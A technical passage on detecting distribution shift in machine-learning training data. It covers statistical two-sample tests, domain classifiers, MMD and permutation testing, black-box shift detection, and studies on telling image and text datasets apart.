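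Comparing SmolLM3 with SmolLM2 did not identify the cause, because the models differed in size, data, architecture and training software. The team had already tested the data and architecture changes in shorter runs, so it suspected the software. The difference that stood out was tensor parallelism, which the team used to divide each layer's weights between two graphics processors. SmolLM3 needed this because it was too large to train on a single processor with the team's setup, but SmolLM2 had not.

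To test the suspicion, the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with SmolLM3's data and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The model trained with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The team then inspected the code and found that both processors used the same seed to set their initial weights. The two parts of each layer, which should have been independent, therefore started out correlated, and the model learned less efficiently.

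The earlier tests missed the bug because all the 3-billion-parameter test runs used tensor parallelism. When the team compared two data mixtures, for example, both runs had the bug, so it could not show up as a difference between them, and the results looked sensible. The team could find it only by comparing against a model trained without tensor parallelism, and SmolLM2 happened to be one.

The team fixed the problem by giving each processor a different seed. It repeated the pair of small runs, and this time the losses and benchmark scores matched. It also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on SmolLM2's recipe. As the team had expected, this model performed better than the original SmolLM2 and worse than a repaired SmolLM3. The team then restarted the main run from scratch, because the bad initial weights had affected everything the model had learned.

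## Tests that compare two samples

With a suitable reference sample, a team can test whether the new data differ from it by more than chance would explain. The z-test on the share of code used one yes-or-no property of each document. Other two-sample tests compare a number (such as a document's length), a category (such as its source), or many properties at once.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

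The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number. For any value x, let F_old(x) be the share of the old sample at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share of the new sample. These are the empirical distribution functions, and each climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

D = max over all x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

For example, suppose 30% of the old documents and 37% of the new ones have at most 500 words, and no other length gives a larger gap. Then D = 0.07. For samples of n and m examples, Wong gives this rule for rejecting the null hypothesis at a false alarm rate of α:

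D > √(−ln(α/2) / 2) × √((n + m) / (n × m))

At α = 0.05 the first factor is about 1.36. With 1,000 documents in each sample, the threshold is 0.061, so a gap of 0.07 is significant.

The same threshold works for lengths, prices or losses, because D depends only on the order of the values. If the analyst replaces every length with its logarithm, D stays the same. The formula assumes that the examples are independent and that few of them have equal values.

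Because the test uses only the order of the values, it can miss a huge change in a few examples. If 1% of the documents become a hundred times longer, the mean length roughly doubles, but the true distribution function changes by at most 0.01. The test's threshold falls to 0.01 only when each sample has about 37,000 documents.

Changes in spread are also hard to detect. NIST's *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample*, a manual page from the US standards agency, compares 62 random numbers from one bell curve with 45 from another that has the same centre. The samples have standard deviations of 1.95 and 0.70, but D is 0.244, below the 0.266 needed for significance at the 5% level. For subtle changes in spread, DataEval recommends the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps over all the data. For rare extremes, it recommends the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails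 but may also react to noise there.

### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test compares counts in categories. Suppose the team from the code example sorts its documents into three types:

| | Code | Articles | Forum posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sample | 200 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| New sample | 240 | 470 | 290 | 1,000 |
| Expected in each if nothing changed | 220 | 485 | 295 | 1,000 |

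The expected counts come from pooling the two samples. The statistic adds up the squared differences from them, each relative to the expected count:

X² = sum over all six cells of (observed − expected)² / expected ≈ 4.73

If the proportions have not changed, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The distribution's shape depends on its degrees of freedom, which equal the number of categories minus one for two samples. With two degrees of freedom, X² exceeds 5.99 in 5% of cases, and the p-value for X² = 4.73 is about 0.09.

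The earlier z-test on the same code counts gave a p-value of 0.03. If the table had only two categories, code and everything else, X² would be 4.66, the square of z = 2.16, and the two tests would agree. Splitting the other documents into articles and forum posts hardly raises X², but it raises the threshold from 3.84 to 5.99. The three-category test can detect changes that the z-test cannot, such as articles replacing forum posts, but it has less power to detect a change in code alone.

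Lancaster University's *Significance Testing* warns that the chi-squared test is unreliable with very small counts and does not work on percentages. Entering 20% and 24% as counts would treat each sample as having 100 documents, and the two-category X² would drop from 4.66 to 0.47.

Like the z-test, it misses any change within a category, such as a shift from encyclopedia articles to tabloid articles. It also ignores the order of the categories, so for star ratings it doesn't account for four stars being closer to five than to one.

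### Testing many features at once

Documents have many measurable features, and a team may want to test them all. As with the 20 stretches of a loss curve, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. For 100 independent tests with a threshold of 0.05, this chance is 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005 to signal a shift. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the tests' individual chances, which is 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05. This bound holds no matter how the features depend on one another, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction when they ran a KS test on each feature.

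The correction greatly reduces power. With 1,000 documents per sample, the test on code had a 58% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 24%. At a threshold of 0.0005, that chance falls to about 9%. The team can make up for this with more data, and it needs less extra data than the drop in power suggests. It needs about 4,000 documents per sample for 80% power, compared with about 1,700 for a single test.

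Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the features are correlated. In the extreme case of 100 copies of the same feature, the overall false alarm rate would be 0.05% instead of 5%. DataEval also offers a correction that controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged features. This suits a team that wants a list of features to investigate and can tolerate a few wrong entries.

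### When only the relation between features changes

Separate tests have a more basic limitation, which no correction removes. Suppose a team trains a model on pairs of questions and answers, and long questions tend to get long answers. A faulty script then shuffles the answers, so that each question is paired with the answer to some other question:

| | Old pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Long question, long answer | 40% | 25% |
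| Long question, short answer | 10% | 25% |
| Short question, long answer | 10% | 25% |
| Short question, short answer | 40% | 25% |

In both columns, half the questions and half the answers are long. The script has not altered any question or answer, so separate tests on question lengths and answer lengths would detect no difference, even with millions of pairs, although the data are now useless for training.

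A chi-squared test on the four combinations would detect the fault easily. With 1,000 pairs in each sample and exactly these proportions, X² is about 198, well above the 5% threshold of 7.81. But twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, most of which would contain no examples. With many features, the team needs a test that can detect changes in combinations without counting each one.

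### The domain classifier

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell old examples from new ones. If it does better than chance on examples it has not trained on, the two samples probably come from different distributions. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new examples, and label the old ones 0 and the new ones 1.
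2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If nothing has changed, each held-out prediction has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the classifier gets 540 of 1,000 balanced held-out examples right. The standard error of its accuracy under the null hypothesis is √(0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0158, so

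z = (0.54 − 0.50) / 0.0158 ≈ 2.5

Only accuracy above chance counts as evidence of a shift here, so the test is one-tailed, and the p-value is about 0.006. This is fairly strong evidence that the samples differ, although the classifier can barely tell them apart, with an accuracy of only 54%.

For the shuffled answers, the best rule is to predict "old" when the two lengths match and "new" when they don't. This is right for 80% of the old pairs and 50% of the new ones, or 65% overall. But the classifier has to be able to learn this rule. Logistic regression weights each feature separately and adds up the results. Because each feature has the same average in both samples, the weights would end up close to zero unless the analyst adds a feature that combines the two lengths. A decision tree could learn the rule.

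The analyst also has to divide the data between training and testing. More training examples can make the classifier more accurate but leave fewer for the test. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, 1,000 held-out examples give the test 81% power if the classifier's true accuracy is 54%, but only 35% if it is 52%.

Accuracy is a poor measure for detecting rare changes. In the earlier example, 1% of the sequences in a Spanish dataset started to come from a Portuguese website. If the old data contained no Portuguese, even a perfect classifier could reach only 50.5% accuracy, because the other 99% of the new sequences look like the old ones. The team would need about 62,000 held-out sequences to detect the change with 80% power. The classifier might be almost certain about each Portuguese sequence, but accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether the classifier was certain or guessing.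 *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) also attributes low power partly to the discrete nature of accuracy. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) describes a variant that compares the classifier's average scores for the two samples, which preserves some information about how certain the classifier was.

When the two samples differ in size, a classifier can have high accuracy without having found any difference between them. With 900 old and 100 new held-out examples, a classifier that labels everything "old" is right 90% of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) uses the binomial test on overall accuracy only when an example is equally likely to come from either sample. The simplest remedy is to discard examples at random from the larger sample until the two are the same size.

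A domain classifier also uses any clue that separates the samples, even one the team doesn't care about. If each document begins with its crawl date, accuracy will be close to 100% even if the rest of the text has not changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking at the examples the classifier most confidently assigns to the new sample, which would reveal the dates in this case.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

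Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole examples without training a classifier. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two examples. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

Here d is the distance between x and y, and σ is the width of the kernel. Identical examples score 1, and the score approaches 0 for examples much further apart than σ. For images or text, the distance depends on how the analyst turns each example into numbers.

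Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, estimate the square of the MMD from three averages:

MMD² = (mean similarity of two different old examples) + (mean similarity of two different new examples) − 2 × (mean similarity of an old and a new example)

If the distributions are the same, an old example is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the terms cancel. Take the old sample {1, 2, 3} and the new sample {4, 5, 6}, with σ = 2. The mean similarity is 0.791 within each sample and 0.376 between them, so

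MMD² = 0.791 + 0.791 − 2 × 0.376 ≈ 0.83

For the interleaved samples {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, the estimate is −0.31. Unlike the true squared distance between two distributions, the estimate can be negative because it leaves out the similarity of each example to itself. Including those terms would push the estimate above zero on average, even when the two distributions are the same.

The kernel's width, σ, determines which differences the test can detect. If σ is very small, only near-duplicates have any similarity, and if it is very large, every pair has a similarity of almost 1. Gretton and colleagues note that the estimated MMD approaches zero at both extremes. A very wide kernel still responds a little to a difference in means, but hardly at all to anything else. As a compromise, they set σ to the median distance between all the examples, which for the numbers 1 to 6 is 2. They call this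 a heuristic, and it can fail. For example, if the data are readings from ten machines with very different typical levels, the median distance reflects the gaps between machines, and a kernel that wide would barely detect an increase in each machine's jitter.

The type of kernel also affects which differences the test can detect. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. A Gaussian kernel can detect any difference if the samples are large enough.

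Large samples require a lot of computation, however, because the estimate uses the similarity of every pair of examples. Two samples of 1,000 examples have about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 have about 20 billion. Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on at most 1,000 new examples for this reason. Gretton and colleagues also give a version that uses each example in only one comparison. It is much faster but noisier, so it needs more data for the same power. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) is a more recent attempt to reduce the computation by approximation.

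### The permutation test

The analyst can get a p-value for the MMD from a permutation test, computed from the data themselves. No single table can supply one, because the MMD values that arise by chance depend on the distribution of the data. If all the examples are independent draws from one distribution, every way of assigning the labels "old" and "new" is equally likely. The analyst can therefore reassign the labels repeatedly, recompute the MMD each time, and see how unusual the real result is.

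With {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, it is possible to check every case. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six numbers carry the label "old". The table uses the difference between the two means, ignoring its sign:

| Difference between the means | Number of splits | Share of splits with a difference at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2.33 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1.67 | 4 | 0.40 |
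| 1.00 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 0.33 | 6 | 1.00 |

The real samples have a difference of 3, the largest possible. Only one other split matches it, the one with {4, 5, 6} as the old sample. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10. The MMD gives the same p-value, since these two splits also have the largest MMD.

No two-sided test of this kind can produce a p-value below 0.10 from three examples on each side. Even if the new sample were {4,000, 5,000, 6,000}, the p-value would be 0.10. With four examples on each side there are 70 splits, so the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

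Larger samples have far too many splits to enumerate. Two samples of 1,000 have about 10⁶⁰⁰, so the analyst draws m of them at random and counts the number, b, whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, just as the lineup protocol counts the real plot. Many programs compute b/m instead, which produces too many false alarms. With m = 20 and a threshold of 0.05, using b/m would give a false alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%.

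The error is worse when the analyst tests many features. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will have b = 0. The faulty formula gives these genes p-values of exactly zero, so they remain significant after any Bonferroni correction. The correct formula requires more permutations as the number of features grows. For 100 features the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, but 999 permutations cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so the test could never reject. The analyst would need at least 1,999 permutations for each feature.

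A permutation test works with any statistic, but the analyst has to repeat every step that uses the sample labels after each reshuffle. If the analyst chose the kernel width that made the real samples look most different, they have to search for the best width again for each reshuffled pair of samples. If they set the width to the median distance between examples, they don't have to recompute it, because it is calculated from all the examples regardless of label.

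### Correlated examples

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that a permutation test keeps its false alarm rate for any statistic, as long as the examples are exchangeable. Examples are exchangeable if swapping their positions does not change the probability of the data. They are often not exchangeable because they come in groups, such as pages from one document or messages from one user.

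Suppose each sample contains 300 chat messages, 100 from each of three users, and no user appears in both samples. One sample may have longer messages simply because it includes a talkative person. If the analyst shuffles individual messages, every reshuffled sample mixes messages from all six users, so an ordinary difference between the real samples looks like a shift.

The size of the error depends on the number of messages per user, g, and on the correlation between two messages from the same user, ρ. Compared with independent messages, the variance of a sample's mean is larger by a factor of

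1 + (g − 1) × ρ

With g = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 10.9. A test of the mean that ignores the grouping then has a false alarm rate of about 55% instead of 5%.

Linguists met this problem when they compared word counts in collections of text. In a comparison of the LOB corpus of British English with the Brown corpus of American English, the chi-squared test marked many words as different. Kilgarriff and Salkie, in *Corpus Similarity and Homogeneity via Word Frequency*, attributed this to how the texts were sampled rather than to the two varieties of English. The compilers had sampled long passages, but the test assumes that words are sampled individually, so any two collections with a similar mix of texts would show such differences. Bestgen later used resampling to show that the chi-squared test gives far too many significant results in such comparisons, even in a version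 that other researchers had modified to fix the problem. Lijffijt et al., in *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping*, offer resampling whole texts as one remedy.

The same remedy works for permutation tests. The analyst keeps each user's messages together and shuffles the labels of the users. Six users can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10, the same as for the six numbers, even with 600 messages. Collecting more messages from the same users would not lower this limit, but adding users would. With ten users in each sample, there are 184,756 possible splits.

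If the same users appear in both samples, for example before and after a software update, the analyst should swap labels within each user instead. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes both schemes, within-block and whole-block exchange. Swapping within users assumes that a user's messages are exchangeable. If consecutive messages belong to one conversation, this assumption fails, and the analyst can swap whole conversations instead. *Multi-level block permutation* finds that shuffling in blocks controls false alarms even when the dependence is strong, but loses some power. The real loss is smaller than it looks, because much of the apparent power of the test on single messages came from its excess of false alarms.

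Grouping also affects the domain classifier. If one user's messages are in both the training set and the held-out set, the classifier can learn to recognize that user's style and reach high accuracy even when there is no shift. The team should put all of a user's messages on one side of the split. It should also compute the p-value by shuffling the sample labels by user, not by message, because the held-out predictions for one user tend to be right or wrong together.

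Sample labels can fail to be exchangeable for other reasons. If the model has already trained on one of the samples, its losses on the two are not comparable. Exchangeability can also fail if each sample comes from a single day's crawl and every day differs a little from the next. Each sample then counts as only one group, however many documents it contains, and the team needs data from several ordinary days to learn how much days usually differ.

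### Choosing a test

No test can guarantee that it will detect every shift at a given sample size. Gretton and colleagues prove this with an example that applies directly to data loading. Suppose a loader used to draw pages from the whole web, but now draws them from a fixed store of a million random pages. The distribution has changed, since most of the web can no longer appear. Yet a sample of 1,000 pages from the store has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats, and it is then indistinguishable from 1,000 pages drawn from the whole web. A team therefore has to choose a test based on the changes it most wants to detect.

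All the tests in the table require independent examples, or a permutation scheme that keeps groups together.

| Test | Data | What it detects | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | One number per example | Shifts in the bulk of the distribution | Changes in the tails or in a small share of examples | Sorting the values |
| Chi-squared | One category per example | Changes in the categories' shares | Changes within a category | Counting, with enough examples in each category |
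| Separate tests with Bonferroni | Many features | A clear change in any one feature | Changes in the relation between features, and small changes when there are many features | One test per feature, and more data for the same power |
| Domain classifier | Many features, or raw text and images | Any difference the classifier can learn, including combinations of features | Rare changes, and patterns too complex for the classifier or its training set | Training a model, and setting aside part of the data for it |
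| MMD with permutation | Any examples with a suitable kernel | Differences in the joint distribution at the scale of the kernel's width | Differences at much finer or coarser scales | Comparing every pair, then reshuffling the labels many times |

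## Choosing what to measure in images and text

A test on document length or source uses one value per document, but a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 1,024 pixels. A shift may affect any of these numbers, or only their combinations. A team can test the raw numbers, or first reduce each image or text to a few numbers and test those. The reduction can make a shift much easier to detect, but it can also hide the shift completely.

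### Why tests on raw pixels lose power

Suppose the 3,072 numbers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift raises the average of one of them by 1. A test on that number alone would need few images to detect the change. But MMD compares whole images by the distances between them, and every number adds noise to those distances. The squared distance between two old images averages 6,144, with a standard deviation of about 157, and the squared distance between an old image and a new one averages 6,145.

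Using many pairs of images reduces the noise. The table shows roughly how many images each sample needs for 80% power at the 0.05 level. In the last column, the shift raises each of the 3,072 numbers by 0.018, which moves the average image by the same total distance.

| Test | One number changes | Every number changes a little |
|---|---|---|
| A single test on the right summary | 16 | 16 |
| Squared distance between the two average images | 400 | 400 |
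| Separate tests with Bonferroni | 53 | 6,500 |

The middle row approximates MMD with a wide kernel. The sample size it needs grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 2,700 examples per sample. Separate tests are efficient if the shift is concentrated in one number and very inefficient if it is spread across many. The right summary would be the affected number if the shift is concentrated and the sum of all the numbers if it is spread out, but the team doesn't know in advance which kind of shift it will face. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so having more dimensions raises the required sample size less than in this example.

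In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed the loss of power in simulations. They drew two samples from normal distributions whose means differed by 1 in a single dimension, then added dimensions in which nothing differed. The MMD test lost power at every kernel width they tried. Setting the width to the median distance gave the most power here, but wider kernels did better on another distribution.

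Some researchers had believed that such tests work well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues trace this belief partly to simulations in which the means differed in every dimension, so the total shift grew with the number of dimensions. They argue that a fair comparison should hold constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and limits how well any test can distinguish them.

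The belief also came from a theorem that the error in estimating the MMD does not depend on the dimension. But if the kernel widens to match the larger distances between points in high dimensions, the true MMD shrinks, and an error of the same size can hide it. Reddi and colleagues left a full theory to future work, and *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the subject as largely unexplored.

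Raw text is even less suitable for direct comparison. If a test compared documents token by token, two copies of a text would differ at almost every position if one started a word later. Counting how often each token occurs avoids this problem, but it produces one number for every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and discards word order.

### Black-box shift detection

Any reduction to fewer numbers will miss some shifts. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts are easy to construct for any of the reductions they studied, but speculate that they are very unlikely unless an adversary designs them. That may be too optimistic, since a reduction that ignores brightness will miss the change when a lamp above the camera starts to fail.

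Black-box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues introduced, uses a classifier the team already has. The team runs the classifier on the new sample and on a reference sample held out from training, then compares the two sets of outputs with a two-sample test. The team doesn't need labels for the new examples or any knowledge of how the classifier works.

The method comes with a guarantee for label shift. If the inputs within each class have not changed, the classifier makes each kind of mistake as often as before, so

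new share predicted as class i = sum over all classes j of P(prediction i | true class j) × new share of class j

These probabilities make up the classifier's confusion matrix. If the matrix is invertible, only one set of true class shares can produce a given set of predicted shares, so the predicted shares change if and only if the true shares do. Lipton and colleagues' proof also requires that every class in the new data occurs in the old data, so it doesn't cover the appearance of a new disease, for instance.

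Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others. If a share s of patients has pneumonia, the classifier flags a share of 0.05 + 0.85 × s on average. When s rises from 0.1% to 5%, the flagged share rises from about 5.1% to 9.25%. A test comparing the flagged shares has 80% power with about 600 patients in each sample.

A much worse classifier, which flags 55% of patients with pneumonia and 45% of the others, also has an invertible confusion matrix. But the share of patients it flags would rise by only half a percentage point, so the test would need about 160,000 patients per sample. If the classifier flagged both groups at the same rate, the matrix would not be invertible, and the test could not detect the shift with any amount of data.

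Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from one of the two samples. With half the fives removed, a KS test on the classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images. It did nearly as well as a test on the true labels, which a team would not have in practice. Training the classifier longer increased the KS test's power.

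Outside label shift, a change in a fixed classifier's outputs is still evidence that the inputs have shifted, because the outputs would not change if the inputs had stayed the same. But unchanged outputs do not rule out a shift. For example, a classifier that recognizes cats equally well in photographs and drawings may give the same outputs after drawings replace the photographs.

### The *Failing Loudly* benchmark

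In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues compared black-box shift detection with other dimensionality reduction methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging images, by removing examples of one class, and by making small changes designed to fool a classifier. Some experiments combined two of these. They varied the strength of the shifts and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They tested between 10 and 10,000 new images at a significance level of 5% and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

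The table shows the percentage of shifts that each method detected. The autoencoder here is a network with random, untrained weights that compresses each image to 32 numbers.

| What the test used | Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities for the ten classes | KS with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS with Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
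| Untrained autoencoder | KS with Bonferroni | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier's most likely class only | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | Not run |

The classifier's probabilities worked best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts, so the guarantee did not apply to them. Keeping only the most likely class reduced detection with 100 images from 47% to 22%. An image that becomes harder to recognize may still get the same label, but with a lower probability. The domain classifier did badly with few images, partly because it had to use half of them for training.

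Small shifts often went undetected. The KS tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 14% of the small shifts and 82% of the large ones with 100 new images. With 10,000 images, they detected all the large shifts but only 54% of the small ones, and they detected the faintest noise 10% of the time.

Removing examples of a class is a label shift, so the guarantee applied, but the tests detected the shift only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. The guarantee covers the underlying distributions, not the number of examples a test needs. Removing a tenth of the zeros from a set with ten equally sized classes lowers their share from 10% to 9.1%, and even a test on the true labels would need about 16,000 images per sample to detect that change with 80% power.

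The overall percentages depend on the mixture of shifts that Rabanser and colleagues chose, so a team should not expect to detect 79% of its own shifts. The comparison between methods is more useful, although it covers only two collections of small images.

### A detectable shift in MNIST

Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests on the original training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had long treated as random samples from one distribution. The tests detected a shift. Many of the images that the domain classifier identified as most distinctive were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred.

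They then compared the two groups of sixes pixel by pixel with KS tests. The smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the 784 pixels. They had chosen the sixes after looking at the data, but correcting for all ten digits would only lower the threshold to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, still far above the smallest p-value. A bigger concern is that one person may have written several of the sixes, which would make the evidence weaker than the p-value suggests.

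The difference is hard to see, and their check of the classifier's accuracy on the most unusual images suggested that it was harmless. But the difference shows that a team should test its reference sample before relying on it. A team that used the MNIST training set as the reference for new digits might have detected this old difference and blamed the new data.

### Activations and learned kernels

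A classifier's final outputs discard much of what its earlier layers compute. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, therefore test activations, the intermediate values inside the network. For a chosen layer, they multiply each incoming value by the weight of each connection it passes through, which gives a table G(x) for an image x. They average these tables over training images of each class and then compute

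distance from class i = size of [G(x) − average table for class i]

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With ten classes, each image becomes ten distances, and ten KS tests with a Bonferroni correction compare the old and new samples. The method needs no extra training.

Arnal and colleagues compared tests on activations with black-box shift detection, which tests the classifier's probabilities, on five image collections altered with noise, blur and geometric changes. With 100 images per sample, the average power was 40.7% for activations and 24.7% for probabilities. With 1,000 images, it was 80.4% and 59.2%. The largest gap was for blurred MNIST digits. At the strongest blur, with half the images affected and 100 images per sample, the power was 92.4% for activations and 5.3% for probabilities.

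Part of this gap exists because the baseline test is strict. For several weak shifts, the test on probabilities almost never rejected, whereas a test whose false alarm rate is actually 5% would normally reject at least 5% of the time. A permutation test might have made better use of the same outputs. The choice of layer also mattered. On a clothing image dataset, the last layer did slightly worse than the probabilities (44.9% against 46.2%), while a layer two steps earlier reached 53.7%.

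Using activations did not improve the detection of label shift. Arnal and colleagues had expected this, because the final outputs already summarize the network's information about the label. Testing the activations and outputs together did not help much either, which they attribute to the stricter Bonferroni correction.

A learned kernel adapts the summary to the two samples. The analyst trains a network on part of the data so that an MMD computed from the network's outputs is large relative to its noise, then runs the test on the rest. Like a domain classifier, this method needs some of the examples for training, whereas a fixed classifier or embedding leaves all the new examples for the test.

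### How well networks tell image datasets apart

Domain classifiers can accurately distinguish large image collections from the web. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to identify which of three collections a picture came from: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) or DataComp (images from a general web crawl). After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new images. Guessing would give 33.3%, and 20 researchers who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

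The result also held for other collections. Liu and He tested all 20 combinations of three datasets from a pool of six, and accuracy was above 62% every time and above 80% in 16 cases. As a control, they randomly divided images from YFCC alone into three groups. A network could memorize which group each training image belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new images.

Liu and He tested whether the networks relied on the content of the images or on technical traces such as compression artefacts. Accuracy fell only to between 75% and 81% when they changed the colours, added noise or blurred the images, so they concluded that such traces were not the main cause of the high accuracy. But a network with only 7,000 parameters also reached 72.4%, which is surprising if the task requires understanding content in a way that people find difficult.

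Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, offer an explanation: the three collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. They trained three modern networks on the same task, reaching 84% to 87% accuracy, then gave them 1,000 artificial textures with no recognizable content. When the textures were originally 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were originally 640 by 640, a common size in CC, they assigned about half to CC.

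To weaken the traces, they also shrank every photograph to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. This supports their explanation, but shrinking an image also destroys some of its content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2 to measure differences in content alone. This network was trained without labels to produce similar outputs for different crops and colourings of the same image. It turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar images get similar embeddings. They grouped the embeddings into three clusters without using the dataset names, then paired each cluster with a dataset so that as many images as possible matched. Only 47% of the images fell into the cluster paired with their dataset. The same procedure placed 82% of CIFAR-10 images in the cluster paired with their class.

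Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than Liu and He suggested. The evidence that image size plays a large role is strong, but clustering probably understates the remaining difference. It groups images by whatever varies most, such as whether they show animals or buildings, so it can miss a difference in style between two collections that contain both. A linear classifier on the same DINOv2 embeddings identified the dataset 67% of the time. Some of that accuracy may still come from traces of image size, which DINOv2's training discourages but may not fully remove.

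The right embedding for monitoring depends on which changes the team wants to detect. DINOv2 should work reasonably well for detecting that street scenes have replaced landscapes, but poorly for detecting a fault in the program that resizes images, because its training tends to make its embeddings insensitive to the traces such a fault leaves.

### How well networks tell text datasets apart

Mansour and Heckel (2024) ran the same kind of experiment on text for training language models in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their makers filtered and deduplicated them in similar ways. A classifier with 160 million parameters still identified the source of 74.8% of new texts, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

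With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, the classifier was right 87.4% of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. Mansour and Heckel then altered the texts to find out what the classifier used, and trained a new classifier on each version:

| Version of the C4 and FineWeb texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model, same format | 83.2% |
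| Rewritten by a language model, little formatting | 66.0% |
| Line breaks, lists and extra spaces removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting accounts for much of the accuracy, but no single feature explains all of it. This matters for tests on text embeddings because a model that represents the meaning of a text may give almost the same embedding to two versions that differ only in their line breaks. Such a test could therefore miss a fault in the program that extracts text from web pages. A team can cover changes in both meaning and formatting by testing embeddings alongside simple counts of line breaks, list markers and unusual characters.

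Mansour and Heckel also trained a small language model on each dataset and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, on the others. The model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 34.4 on new FineWeb texts and 34.2 on C4 texts, a difference in loss of only about 0.006 nats per token. If that model's data loader switched from FineWeb to C4, the training loss would hardly change. But a trained classifier that is right 87.4% of the time would need only 20 texts, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, to detect the change with about 97% power.

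The loss would have been more informative for a switch in the other direction, from C4 to FineWeb. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on C4 and 39.2 on FineWeb, a difference in loss of 0.25 nats.

### Monitoring a training mixture

These accuracies suggest that a domain classifier will detect almost any change of supplier, filter or text extractor. The team therefore learns little from an alarm after a planned change. Checking which features differ and whether the sources are still in the intended proportions is more useful.

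A domain classifier is poorly suited to checking proportions. Mansour and Heckel point out that two datasets may contain the same sources in different amounts, in which case most texts could have come from either dataset. Suppose source A supplies 50% of the old data and 60% of the new, and source B supplies the rest. The best possible rule labels every text from A "new" and every text from B "old", and it is right only 55% of the time, even if A and B are perfectly distinguishable.

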